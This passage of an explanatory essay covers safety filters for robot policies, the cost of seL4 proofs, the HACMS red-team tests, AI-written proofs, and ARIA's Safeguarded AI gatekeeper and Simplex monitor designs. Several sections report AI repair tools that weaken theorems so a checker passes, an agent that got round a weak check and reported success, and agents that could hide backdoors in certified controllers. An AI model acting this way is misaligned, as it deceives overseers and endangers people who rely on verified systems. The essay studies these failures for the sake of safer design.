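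The filter sits between the policy and the motors and picks the permitted command closest to the policy's own. Suppose a VLA keeps commanding 0.5 m/s towards the wall. The filter passes the command on unchanged until the robot is 0.35 m away, then lowers the speed. A real arm has several joints and must avoid many obstacles, so a small optimisation program finds the closest command that satisfies all the inequalities.

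This example assumes that the robot can change its speed instantly. If it can only brake at b metres per second squared, h also has to subtract its stopping distance, v²/(2b), where v is its current speed. At 1 m/s with b = 2, the robot has to start braking at full strength at least 0.35 m from the wall.

*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) adds such a filter to π0.5. The filter builds h from sensor data as the robot works, and covers the whole arm and anything it is holding. On a simulated benchmark with obstacles, it raised the collision avoidance rate from 23.1% to 91.2%. The robot also completed more tasks with the filter, perhaps because collisions had been spoiling some attempts. Wilkinson and colleagues also ran the filter on a real arm, with moving obstacles and people getting in the way.

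The filter did not require retraining π0.5, so a company can update its generalist policy every month and keep the same filter. Engineers have to revise the filter only if the robot's body, its surroundings or the safety rules change.

### What a filter cannot catch

The remaining 8.8% in the VLPSA tests shows that adding a barrier function doesn't guarantee safety in practice. If the cameras miss a glass door, h doesn't include it and the filter will let the arm hit it. The robot also has to check often enough. With α = 2, a robot 0.6 m from the wall may move at 1 m/s, but it would hit the wall if it waited a full second before checking again.

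In some situations no command is safe enough. If a person walks quickly towards a robot that has its back to a wall, the distance between them shrinks whatever the robot does. A filter can also leave a robot stuck in front of an obstacle, because it corrects one command at a time and doesn't plan a way round. Housework also requires contact, such as touching a table to wipe it, so someone has to specify which contacts are acceptable.

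Stopping is not always safe, since a humanoid robot that freezes mid-step may fall. In *CLIFT* (2026), a general model sends a humanoid rough targets for its arms and walking, while a separate learned controller keeps it balanced. A safety filter for such a robot would have to account for balance as well as distance.

A filter that measures distance also can't detect harm that involves no collision. A robot can put the good plates in the rubbish or store bleach in a drinks bottle without breaking any limit on speed or force. Some filters do include rules about meaning, but someone has to think of each rule first. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) cites one that enforces "semantic safety constraints", which could forbid, for instance, carrying water over a laptop.

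Many of these mistakes happen slowly enough for a predictor to help prevent them. A robot that works in steps such as "put the plates in the bin" could check each step with a gate like the one in the Scientist AI design, and ask the owner before acting if an objection is likely. Google DeepMind is working on something similar. Parada describes a new benchmark that tests whether the model planning a robot's work refuses unsafe actions and asks a person for help when unsure.

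## Verified software in seL4 and HACMS: what a proof costs to write and keep

Operating-system software gives the best idea of how much work it takes to revise a verified controller, because one team has kept a very large proof up to date since 2009. The proof is about seL4, a *microkernel*, or small core of an operating system. The microkernel has full control of the hardware and decides which programs may use which parts of memory. Everything else, including the software for cameras and networks, runs on top of it as ordinary programs.

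A microkernel works much like a narrow controller, though it doesn't steer anything. It receives a request, checks its records and picks one of a fixed set of responses. It can also keep several controllers on one computer from interfering with each other.

### What the seL4 proof covers

Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *seL4*, describe a proof that 8,700 lines of C code always do what a written specification requires. They described the kernel at three levels of detail. The job of choosing which program runs next shows the difference:

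- The abstract specification requires only that the kernel pick some program that is ready to run, or wait.
- The executable specification adds a method, which is to search a set of queues from the highest priority to the lowest.
- The C code stores those queues as linked lists in memory.

The proof connects each level to the one above it. The team defined when a detailed state and an abstract state represent the same situation. They proved that whenever the detailed version takes a step from a matching state, the abstract version can take a step that keeps the two matching. By induction, the C code never does anything the abstract specification doesn't allow.

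Most of the work went into *invariants*, properties that hold before and after every operation, such as every link in a list having a correct link back. Invariants took 80% of the effort in the proof connecting the two specifications, because each must hold across the whole kernel. Even a function unrelated to a list could overwrite one of its links, so the team had to prove that it doesn't.

The proof holds whatever the programs running on the kernel do, even if they are malicious. It rules out, in the kernel, crashes, endless loops and the memory errors that hackers most often exploit. But it assumes that the compiler, the hardware, 600 lines of assembly code and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct. Later proofs removed the need to trust the compiler for one type of processor. They also showed that the kernel stops a program from changing or reading another program's data without permission,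 although a program might still learn something from how long operations take.

Designing and programming the seL4 kernel took about 2.5 person-years, and the proof took about 20. Nine of those 20 person-years went into general tools and libraries, so Klein and colleagues expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take six person-years. The proof had 200,000 lines, or 23 for each line of C. Its last stage alone exposed 160 bugs, and testing, early use and automatic code analysis had found only 16 of them.

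### Small changes and broken invariants

Klein and colleagues also recorded what it cost to update the proof when they changed the kernel:

| Change | Work on the kernel | Work on the proof |
|---|---|---|
| A local optimisation that doesn't affect behaviour | Small | Small, roughly in proportion to the change |
| A new system call that combines existing ones | 1 day | Less than 1 person-week |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Several person-months | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
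| Reply capabilities, a faster way for programs to answer each other | Less than 5% of the code | About 1 person-year |

The number of lines changed is a poor guide to how much proof work a change requires. The third change altered 12% of the existing prototype and added another 37%, but it needed only minor adjustments to the old invariants. Reply capabilities were a far smaller change, but they violated assumptions used in proofs throughout the kernel.

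The team could not always tell in advance which kind of change it faced. In a message to the project's mailing list, Gerwin Klein (2015) called predicting the effort for a new proof "a bit of a black art". He considered the upkeep significant but sustainable, partly because the team tried to choose changes that suited the existing design. The verified code also needed no bug fixes, which are a large part of maintaining ordinary software.

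Large features can still go unproved for years. In 2026, the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* announced that the company Proofcraft had proved the correctness of a version of seL4 for *mixed-criticality* systems, in which urgent and less important tasks share a processor. The foundation described the result as years in the making. The proof applies to one type of processor, and Proofcraft is now adapting it to another.

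seL4 is therefore verified only in particular configurations. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025), every version from 4.0.0 to 13.0.0 had a bug that could crash the kernel on some Intel-type processors. No proof covered that configuration. Version 17.0.0 fixed further problems in code outside the proofs, several of which the AI company Anthropic had reported. Extending the proofs also revealed some of the problems fixed in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026).

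### Hacking a helicopter in flight

The High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) tested whether proofs like this protect real vehicles. DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran it in three 18-month phases. Its main aircraft were a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter big enough for two people. DARPA hired a *red team* of professional hackers to attack them. The results below come from *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) and *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, by the seL4 team.

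| Test | What the red team had | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original vehicles | Six weeks, with all source code and documents | It took over the quadcopter in flight, and could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere |
| Quadcopter after phase 1 | The same | It could not break in |
| Both aircraft after phase 2 | The same, plus full control of the computer's Linux section | It destroyed the camera software on the quadcopter but could not affect the flight of either aircraft |
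| Helicopter flight in February 2017 | Malicious camera software and a virus on a USB stick | It compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter flew safely with a pilot on board |

In phase 1, the researchers rewrote much of the quadcopter's software in a language that rules out memory errors. They proved that the quadcopter ignores any message that is malformed or lacks the right credentials, and that its motor controller eventually acts on every valid message that reaches it. They checked properties of the whole system using assume-guarantee contracts, as in the example of the two solar plants.

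Phase 2 was more realistic because it left some untrustworthy software in place. The mission computer ran seL4 with two sections, one for the security-critical code and one for ordinary Linux with the camera software. Once the red team controlled Linux, the worst it could do was send false camera data, which the mission software checked before using.

Most of the code on the aircraft had no proof of full correctness. The new language prevents crashes but doesn't guarantee that a program computes the right answer, and the network software was ordinary C. The argument connecting the separate proofs to the security of the whole helicopter was informal. The programme excluded physical attacks and radio jamming, and assumed that the hardware worked. Six weeks without a successful attack is strong evidence of security, but it doesn't prove that no attack exists.

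A fairly small verified part can limit the effects of a large unverified one, which is encouraging for narrow controllers. Phase 3 added a *geofence*, a runtime monitor that keeps the aircraft inside a set area whatever the other software commands. A learned model could run in the Linux section under the same limits. The proofs would restrict where a bad decision could send the aircraft, but they would not make the model's decisions good.

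Boeing engineers who were not specialists in proof did most of the work on the helicopter. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* says that building such systems costs less than traditional testing. That claim depends on reusing seL4, whose original proof others had already paid for.

### AI-written proofs

Engineers can use proofs from an AI system they don't trust, since a program checks them, but until recently AI systems weren't good enough to save much labour on real systems code. According to Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, the best earlier result on seL4 was GPT-4 proving 27% of 340 selected theorems. Their small model, which can run on a company's own computers, proved 52% of 660 theorems. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) reports proving 77.6% of another set by combining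 a language model with conventional proof tools. Because the sets differ, the percentages are only a rough measure of progress.

*VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) measured cost as well as success on 849 proof tasks from eight verified systems written in Rust, including an operating system and a storage system. The AI received the code and its specification and had to write the proof. In the normal version, it could also use the statements of any *lemmas*, or intermediate results, that human experts had chosen. All the models below worked through general coding agents.

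| Model | Tasks | Proved | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (April 2025) | All 849 | 17% | 3 min | $0.80 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | All 849 | 50% | 4 min | $1.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | All 849 | 81% | 7 min | $5.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | All 849 | 94% | 15 min | $13.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 460 without the experts' lemmas | 87% | 31 min | $52 |

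The models probably hadn't memorised the answers. The two Claude models did about as well on an operating system that was not public when they were trained, and Sonnet's proofs shared few lines with the human ones. The models also completed 33 proofs that the experts had not yet finished.

The hardest project was a controller for managing groups of servers, where Opus proved only 41% of the tasks without lemmas, at $96 each. Many of the project's proofs need an *inductive* invariant, a property that must hold at the next step if it holds at the current one. Suppose a counter starts at 0 and goes up by 2 at each step, and we want to prove that it never reaches 7. "The counter is not 7" isn't inductive, because 5 satisfies it and the next value is 7. The stronger claim that the counter is always even is inductive and rules out 7. Finding such a claim is much harder in a system with thousands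 of lines of specification.

Newer models can handle whole projects. In *Vero* (2026), GPT-5.5 met 87.3% of the specifications when it had to write both the code and the proofs. Agents tended to settle on an implementation early and then struggle with the remaining proofs, even though rewriting the code might have made those proofs easier. The seL4 team, by contrast, changed the design and the code during the proof, and considered this essential to finishing on time.

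Specialised proof software may still save money. *RAIN* (2026) proved over 90% of the theorems on several benchmarks and cost much less than general coding agents on theorems that both could prove. A general agent had a slightly higher success rate with the strongest model tested.

These results complicate the choice between narrow controllers and general agents, because general agents are now among the best tools for building narrow controllers. But an agent that writes proofs works at design time, so it can run on an isolated computer without access to the helicopter or the grid. A predictor might do much of the same work by ranking possible proof steps by their chance of success, with a simple program trying them in that order, though none of these experiments tested that.

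### Repairing a proof after its main assumption fails

Maintenance usually means changing an existing proof, and *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (Wang, 2026) is the most detailed record of an AI system doing this. CertiGC is a verified *garbage collector*, a program that finds memory other programs no longer need and makes it available again. It sorts objects by age and usually searches only the young ones, since most objects are needed only briefly.

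The original proof relied on old objects never pointing to younger ones, which was true as long as programs couldn't change objects after creating them. A new version allowed changes, so an old object could point to a younger one, and a collector that searched only the young objects might discard something still in use. The new version therefore keeps a list of all such pointers and treats the objects they lead to as still in use.

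The old assumption, used throughout the proof, was now false. OpenAI's coding agent Codex proposed replacing it with the property that every pointer from an old object to a younger one is on the list. Wang judged that this was the right property, and Codex did most of the work of updating 18 files to use it. The agent was active for 59 hours over ten days, used its tools 13,305 times and received 415 prompts from Wang.

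The proof checker accepted the main theorem on 29 April. Two days later, an audit found that the specification of the C program still contained an assumption from the earlier human proof. The new proof was valid, but the assumption excluded the behaviour the new version was meant to support. Removing it took another round of repairs.

Measured from the first event to the last on each day, the sessions total 106.5 hours, or about three working weeks. The reply capabilities in seL4 also broke a central invariant, and updating that proof took about a person-year. The comparison suggests a large saving in time, but it is loose because the programs differ, people had been preparing the CertiGC change since November 2024, and Wang ran no trial without AI.

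Even a change that leaves a program's behaviour the same can break its proof, because the proof may depend on how the code is written. *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (2026) tested this by restructuring short verified programs and checking whether their old proofs still worked. It concludes that verifying a program once doesn't show that its proof will still work after such a change. This is less of a problem if an AI system can write a new proof with little effort, provided the new proof is of the same theorem.

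### Errors that a valid proof leaves in place

An AI system can make a failing proof pass by changing what it proves. *Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development* (2026) describes how repair tools can weaken a theorem or add a convenient assumption, so that the checker correctly accepts the result. Small edits, each acceptable when someone approved it, can add up to a different theorem. In a proof about a double-tank system, 84 of 100 named statements and definitions kept exactly the same formal content.

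Software can prevent some of this. *ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lets a reviewer lock a statement together with the definitions it depends on. In 344 runs, an AI agent never succeeded in changing a locked statement. The tool also looks for signs that a statement doesn't mean what its author intended, for example by searching for counterexamples. When it flagged a statement as wrong, it was right 88% to 96% of the time. A person still has to decide what the statement should be, a problem the Safeguarded AI programme also faces.

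Testing remains necessary too. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), AI agents wrote security software with proofs, but some mistakes remained. One encoder was correct for only one of its possible settings. Another program used values in the wrong order when deriving encryption keys and still passed every proof requirement. Test data, trials with other software and human review of the specifications caught errors that the proof tool missed. In another case, an agent got round a weak check and reported success.

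Finding errors in a specification takes less work than reproving a kernel, because a specification is much shorter than its proof, but the reviewers must know what the software is for. A predictor could help by estimating how likely each statement in the specification is to match the designers' intentions, so that reviewers could start with the doubtful ones.

In seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), Philipp Scholl of ABB, which makes protection and control systems for energy and transport, explains that European law now requires prompt software updates over a product's long life, but changing a certified safety function can mean certifying it again. ABB's approach is to use seL4 to separate the safety functions from the other software, so that engineers can update the other software without affecting them. The same document describes a deadlock over formal verification,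 in which regulators won't require it until the tools and the supply of trained people mature, and companies won't invest in those until regulators create a market. That may be starting to change, since the draft European security standard for operating systems now includes formal verification.

### The upkeep of a thousand controllers

As an invented example, suppose a country relies on 1,000 verified controllers, and each needs two revisions a year at 200 hours per revision. The revisions would take 400,000 hours a year, or the work of about 220 people at 1,800 hours each. If AI cut the effort tenfold, they would take about 22 people.

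The seL4 record suggests that those 200 hours may be an average of many small revisions and a few very large ones. If a routine revision takes 40 hours and one that breaks a central invariant takes a full person-year, an average of 200 hours means that about one revision in eleven breaks a central invariant, and those revisions would account for over 80% of the work. This mix is probably pessimistic for something like droop control, because most controllers are much simpler than an operating-system kernel. The estimate also suggests that designers can save more time by choosing invariants that will survive later changes than by speeding up routine repairs.

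A tenfold cut in the total is optimistic, because AI has mainly reduced the effort of writing proofs. Suppose 40 of the 200 hours go to reviewing the specification, testing and certification, and AI doesn't shorten them. Cutting the other 160 hours tenfold leaves 16, so each revision takes 56 hours and the total is about 62 person-years. Even if those 160 hours fell to zero, the total would still be about 44 person-years.

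Computing costs look manageable. Yang and colleagues doubt that many developers would pay tens or hundreds of dollars to verify one function each time they edit it, and they are surely right about ordinary apps. But if each of the 1,000 controllers had 100 functions, and an AI system reproved all of them from scratch at every revision for $52 per function, computing would cost about $10 million a year. At $150,000 per person-year, the original 220 person-years would cost $33 million.

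One general model doing the same 1,000 jobs would have no proofs to repair, and it might adapt to many changes that would force engineers to revise a narrow controller. But its developers would have to retest every job after each update. With four updates a year and 50 hours of testing per job each time, they would need 200,000 hours, or about 110 person-years. Maintaining the general model would take less work than the 62 person-years for the controllers only if testing took less than 28 hours per job per update.

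Automated tests could well bring the figure below that for jobs where mistakes do little harm and are easy to spot. Testing for rare, dangerous failures takes much longer, as it does for driverless cars.

The 1,000 controllers could share a verified kernel, standard components and proofs with adjustable values, like the braking rates in RSS. Sharing would reduce the routine work, but a change to a shared part could affect every controller. Version 17.0.0 of seL4 and the two major releases before it each required changes to any software that uses the kernel directly.

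## The Safeguarded AI programme: using AI to design and certify controllers

Building a thousand verified controllers would be far more practical if AI systems could write both the controllers and the proofs. The main public attempt at this is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It set out in 2024 to show that AI can do this for systems such as power grids and supply chains. In 2026 ARIA dropped its second round of funding for physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. As a result, the programme has described the method in detail but produced little evidence of how well it works on physical machines.

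### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the theory behind the programme. David Dalrymple was the programme's first director, and his co-authors include Bengio. A *guaranteed safe* AI system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, which may be a proof that the system always meets a specification or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. The guarantee needs an environment model (which the paper calls a world model), a specification and a *verifier*, which checks whether the system meets the specification in that model.

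The thermostat's proof had all three parts. The framework extends the idea to systems whose parts are learned, uncertain or approximate, and ranks the options for each part by how much safety they would provide:

| Part | Weakest option | An option in between | Strongest option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment model | None, so the assumptions stay hidden in the training data | A partly learned model that human experts have fully audited | None, because the specification holds in every possible world |
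| Specification | None | Hand-written rules for a few limited properties | Everything people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier | None | Automated search for inputs that cause failures | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

One system can mix these levels. Engineers might use exact physics for a car's sensors and much looser assumptions about pedestrians.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't justify enough confidence in a dangerous system, because testers may miss the inputs that matter. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later cut the rate to under 0.4%. The analogy fits a narrow controller much better than a general agent, because a narrow controller, like a bridge, has one job and fairly well-understood operating conditions.

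### The gatekeeper workflow

Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's original thesis, proposed a *gatekeeper* that lets an AI system operate only within agreed limits. Suppose a town wants a controller for its water tank. The workflow would go roughly like this:

1. AI systems draft a model from drawings, measurements and scientific papers, and human experts audit it. In the tank's model, a fully open inlet valve raises the water by at most 0.1 m a minute, and the valve takes five minutes to close.
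2. People write a specification with AI help. Here, the water must never rise above 10 m.
3. An AI system trains a controller, perhaps a neural network that fills the tank when electricity is cheap.
4. An AI system searches for a certificate that the controller meets the specification.
5. A small, trusted program checks the certificate. If the check fails, the search continues, ideally with a counterexample to learn from.

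Dalrymple and colleagues note that a proof checker can be a few hundred lines of human-written code. People then have to trust the checker, the model and the specification, but not the AI systems that did steps 3 and 4.

The specification can set a limit on a probability. One of Dalrymple's examples limits the chance that a controller injures someone who would have been unharmed if the controller had done nothing. That suits a machine whose actions are the main danger. It would be a poor specification for aircraft collision avoidance, because a system that never gave an order would satisfy it.

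The programme also accepted guarantees weaker than those the framework calls strong. Dalrymple and colleagues number their verifiers from 0 to 10 and require level 8 or higher for a strong guarantee. In its thesis, the programme accepted level 7, where the risk estimate is sure to become correct only with unlimited computing time. An engineer who stopped the calculation after a week wouldn't know how far off the estimate was.

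### Main controller, monitor and backup

Checking a large neural network in every possible situation may take too much computing. Dalrymple therefore also allowed checks while the system runs, with a backup ready to take over. Engineers already had a design for this, *Simplex*, which *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates to about 20 years earlier. Simplex has an unverified high-performance main controller, a simple verified backup, and a verified runtime monitor that switches control between them.

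For the tank, the backup just closes the valve. Every minute, the monitor calculates how full the main controller's next action would leave the tank if nobody drew any water. If the backup could still prevent an overflow from that level, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the backup takes over at once.

The monitor therefore needs to know which states are *recoverable*. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines these as safe states from which the backup can keep the system in recoverable states forever. Let L be the water level in metres and v the valve's opening, from 0 (closed) to 1 (fully open). The backup needs 5v minutes to close the valve. The average opening during that time is v/2, so the water rises by another 0.1 × v/2 × 5v = 0.25v² metres. A state is recoverable if:

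L + 0.25v² ≤ 10

Suppose the main controller keeps opening the valve when the tank is nearly full:

| Minute | Level | Opening | Proposed opening | L + 0.25v² a minute later | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.70 m | 0.6 | 0.8 | 9.77 + 0.16 = 9.93 | Allow |
| 1 | 9.77 m | 0.8 | 1.0 | 9.86 + 0.25 = 10.11 | Switch to the backup |

The backup closes the valve over the next four minutes, and the water stops rising at 9.93 m or lower. The monitor allows only actions that end in a recoverable state, and the backup never leaves the recoverable states, so by induction the tank never overflows. The proof doesn't depend on how the main controller works, so the main controller could be a neural network or even a general agent.

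*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) uses this kind of one-step prediction. Another common method adds a safety margin to the current state instead. In the tank, L + 0.25v² can grow by at most 0.18 in a minute, so the monitor could switch to the backup whenever this value exceeds 9.82. This method is simpler but more cautious, because at minute 1 the backup would take over even if the main controller was about to close the valve itself.

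Switching back needs a rule too, or the two controllers might keep swapping control. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, the monitor waits until the backup has stabilised the system before switching back.

The backup can be very simple. In Auto GCAS, which keeps fighter aircraft from hitting the ground, the backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls up, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021). But the monitor and backup must run correctly in every control cycle. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) warns that the guarantee is lost if an operating-system fault crashes either one. That is a good reason to run them on a verified kernel such as seL4.

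Recoverable states are usually much harder to find than they were for the tank. The safe regions for ACAS X took a lot of manual work, and they covered only two aircraft. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies this difficulty as a limit on how well Simplex can work. The backup keeps interrupting the main controller unnecessarily if engineers underestimate the recoverable region, and it may take over too late if they overestimate it.

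A monitor can also look for signs that the model is wrong. If the water rises by 0.15 m in a minute, more is coming in than the model allows, perhaps from heavy rain. Closing the valve may then not be enough, because the proof for that backup used the same model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving backups weaker assumptions than the main system, though their specification would then be more limited. An overflow pipe would be a good backup here because it drains water from any source, up to the pipe's capacity.

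### From power grids to cybersecurity

ARIA originally planned to fund tools for writing models and checking proofs, machine learning research to produce controllers and certificates, and projects that would apply the results. ARIA (2024) budgeted £5.4 million for a first round of ten teams working on applications and £8.4 million for a second round about a year later. It planned to give one organisation £18 million for the machine learning work and set a deadline of 1 October 2025 for that grant.

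By the end of November, ARIA had cancelled it. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he would probably not have chosen any of the applicants. General AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon gain many of the necessary abilities without ARIA's help.

Nora Ammann later took over as director. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, she confirmed that the £18 million had moved to tools and gave a second reason for the new direction. The original plan was partly meant to build international agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers. That agreement now looked less likely to come in time, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient.

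ARIA also dropped the second round of application projects for physical systems. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, the projects were meant to demonstrate a much less risky way of deploying AI than as a general-purpose chatbot. The plan depended on the possibility that companies might not make dangerous AI openly available. ARIA concluded that events had disproved this, and that cybersecurity now had the most urgent need for guaranteed tools. Dalrymple added in the interview that information technology projects produce feedback much faster.

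ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a May call for proposals, offered £20 million for verified security software and for an independent team of hackers to attack it every eight weeks. ARIA has since funded eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration had been a verified firewall.

ARIA's stated reasons for the change do not include any failure of certified controllers, but the change did move the programme towards problems that are easier to model. ARIA describes attacks carried out purely through code as having a bounded surface that people could, in principle, characterise completely. Nobody could characterise a city's roads or weather completely. Success in cybersecurity would show that AI can produce large proofs cheaply, but not whether people can write good enough models of physical systems.

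### What the application projects delivered

The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that the first round had nine teams. One of them, SAILS, led by the start-up HASH, works on pharmaceutical supply chains. ARIA reports that the team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply chain processes and identified the most promising uses. It is now working with industrial partners to build and test AI tools.

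SAGEflex, the Oxford project on household energy devices, still lacks the safety guarantee it set out to provide. A project by AstraZeneca and the University of Birmingham is due to run until November 2027, according to the university's *Safeguarded AI TA3*.

These results fall well short of a certified controller in service, but the first round wasn't designed to produce one. Dalrymple's thesis describes it as part-time work to find out what users need and to draft models and specifications by hand before the programme's tools were ready. The second round would have been a better test, but it was cancelled.

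The original selection criteria also limit what success could have shown about coverage. Dalrymple wanted early applications that scientists already understood well, that weren't too sensitive to small changes in starting conditions, and that had existing controllers to compare with. The remaining difficulty should come from the number of components or the amount of computing needed. Grid balancing meets these conditions quite well, but tidying a stranger's kitchen doesn't. The thesis does, however, list robots in human environments as an area to explore.

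### Agents or a predictor as the designer

ARIA expects fleets of AI agents to do most of the design work. Ammann describes a shared database in which agents store models, programs and proofs, work on many approaches at once, and record the ones that fail. An agent can add a theorem only with a proof that the checker accepts. A small human team would set goals and audit the specifications and assumptions.

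Agents are already fairly good at writing the proofs. ARIA's 2026 call cites a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications. Off-the-shelf language models wrote a program with a valid proof for 82%, 44% or 27% of the tasks, depending on the proof language.

A predictor could do some of this work if an ordinary search program queried it. Suppose engineers describe a tank controller by six settings with 20 possible values each, which makes 64 million designs. If the predictor took a tenth of a second to estimate each design's chance of passing the check, evaluating them all would take 74 days. If the predictor can also assess partial designs, the program could instead choose one setting at a time and keep the 100 most promising partial designs at each stage. That takes at most 12,000 estimates, or 20 minutes, and the program would then send the best designs to the checker.

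Dalrymple's original plan included something similar, with neural networks guiding search algorithms that would otherwise be too slow. Ordinary computation also produced some of the controllers and certificates in earlier cases. Dynamic programming produced the ACAS X table, and a training loop with a solver produced the first neural Lyapunov functions, but in both cases people had already defined the problem.

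| | Fleet of agents | Predictor with search |
|---|---|---|
| Possible designs | Agents can invent new kinds of controller | Engineers have to define the options first |
| Access | Agents run code and write to shared files | The predictor only answers questions, and a simple program runs the search |
| Human work | Mostly auditing | Auditing, plus turning the problem into a search |
| Evidence | Many verified programs and repaired proofs | Success on well-defined problems, but no test with a general predictor |

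Agents therefore save the most work when nobody knows what form the controller should take, or when a failed proof requires rethinking the model. People with a predictor could do the same work more slowly, and the delay would matter most for a thousand controllers that all need regular revision.

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest an agent that interacts only with a theorem prover and has knowledge only of mathematics and computer science, which would give it little opportunity to seek power. It could search for certificates, but it couldn't build the model of the tank, which takes knowledge of valves and weather.

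### Bad designs that pass the check

ARIA states in its call that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". This is true of the property in the specification, but trust in the AI is still needed for other things a design might do.

A controller that keeps the tank empty will never let it overflow. Engineers would quickly notice that and require a minimum level, but they might miss a controller that opens and shuts the valve every few minutes to follow the price of electricity and wears out the pipes within two years. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this problem under Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when people or machines optimise for it. A system that optimises harder needs a more accurate specification.

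Replacing agents with a predictor and a search program doesn't remove this risk, because the search can exploit a gap in the specification without any intention. Suppose one certified design in 1,000 causes a harm that the specification misses. Picking a certified design at random carries a 0.1% risk of that harm. But if the harmful designs also save the most electricity, picking the one that saves the most out of 10,000 will almost certainly select a harmful design. Dalrymple and colleagues reduce the pressure to optimise by requiring specifications that a system can satisfy completely, after which further optimisation gains nothing.

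An untrustworthy agent could also deliberately look for a harmful design. It might produce a controller that behaves well until it receives a particular sequence of sensor readings. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that such a *backdoor* in a neural network can be extremely hard to detect. A proof rules out backdoors that violate the specification, but not those that cause harm while satisfying it.

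How much AI can help the programme still depends on how aligned and reliable the agents are. Ammann lists this dependence as an open question and asks whether developers will be able to keep steering frontier models through 2030. A separate predictor could help with the audit by estimating how likely the tank's owners are to regret installing each design. Engineers could also accept only controllers simple enough to read, though this would exclude most neural networks.

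### Incomplete models

Critics of guaranteed safe AI object that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a controller that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If each step is an hour and ε is 1 in 10,000, this lower bound is 99.8% for a day but 42% for a year.

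They suggest certifying a system for a limited period and verifying it again before it continues. This would help the town only if each review included new evidence about the tank, because repeating the same proof every morning would leave the yearly risk unchanged. Someone also has to estimate ε, which is a suitable job for a predictor.

They propose proving that a controller is safe for every human action in a permitted set, instead of predicting which action people will choose. This makes the controller more cautious. A driverless car, for example, needs a much longer gap if the vehicle ahead might stop instantly.

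Another of their replies is that AI systems can endanger humanity only if they can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would mean that accurate models are possible. This is less convincing, because a model can be good enough for one plan to succeed without covering every way a controller could cause harm.

Their best reply is that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit. The Iberian blackout supports this, since each company's controls depended on the others working as required. But people may still not check the assumptions that a model makes explicit.

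### Missing specifications

Bengio helped write the 2024 framework, but in later work he cites the length of a foolproof specification as a drawback of the approach. Dalrymple and colleagues agree that specification gets harder as tasks become more open-ended. They ask how anyone could formalise a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice, when the harm depends on many facts about the user's life. Their own example specification for a household robot includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans", a goal that engineers would still have to translate into mathematics.

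They answer that most other approaches also need a formal target. A developer who trains an agent with rewards has to turn good behaviour into a number, and a learned reward can be harder to inspect than a written rule. They also expect AI to help by proposing specifications, criticising them, and finding cases where two versions disagree. For the tank, an AI system could show the engineers one controller that moves the valve twice a day and another that moves it 200 times, so that they can decide whether the difference matters.

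Some specifications are also easier to write for a whole system than for its parts. Nobody can define precisely which camera images contain a pedestrian, but engineers can require a self-driving car not to hit one. This gives them a property to prove, though the proof still depends on assumptions about how often the camera fails.

These replies work much better for narrow controllers than for general agents. Even so, Ammann's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* says it is "genuinely hard" to get the specifications and assumptions right for a real system, which is why ARIA hires hackers to attack its verified software.

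### People outside the proof

A proof about a control system doesn't cover an employee who gives away a password or a manager who switches off an alarm. ARIA excludes deception of staff, faulty configuration, compromised suppliers and physical attacks from what it calls *pure cyber*. In its call, ARIA estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so even perfect proofs would not prevent the other 60–70%. ARIA argues that defenders could then concentrate on the rest.

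Proofs also can't settle whose interests a specification should serve. Farmers may want the town's water in July, while the fire service wants a full tank. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that formal specifications make such conflicts easier to handle democratically, because outsiders can read the rule and challenge it. People could debate the ACAS X costs this way, for example. There may be no such rule to read for a neural network's learned preferences. Most residents can't read temporal logic, though, so ARIA is also funding research on how affected groups can set acceptable risks and hold the systems' operators to account.

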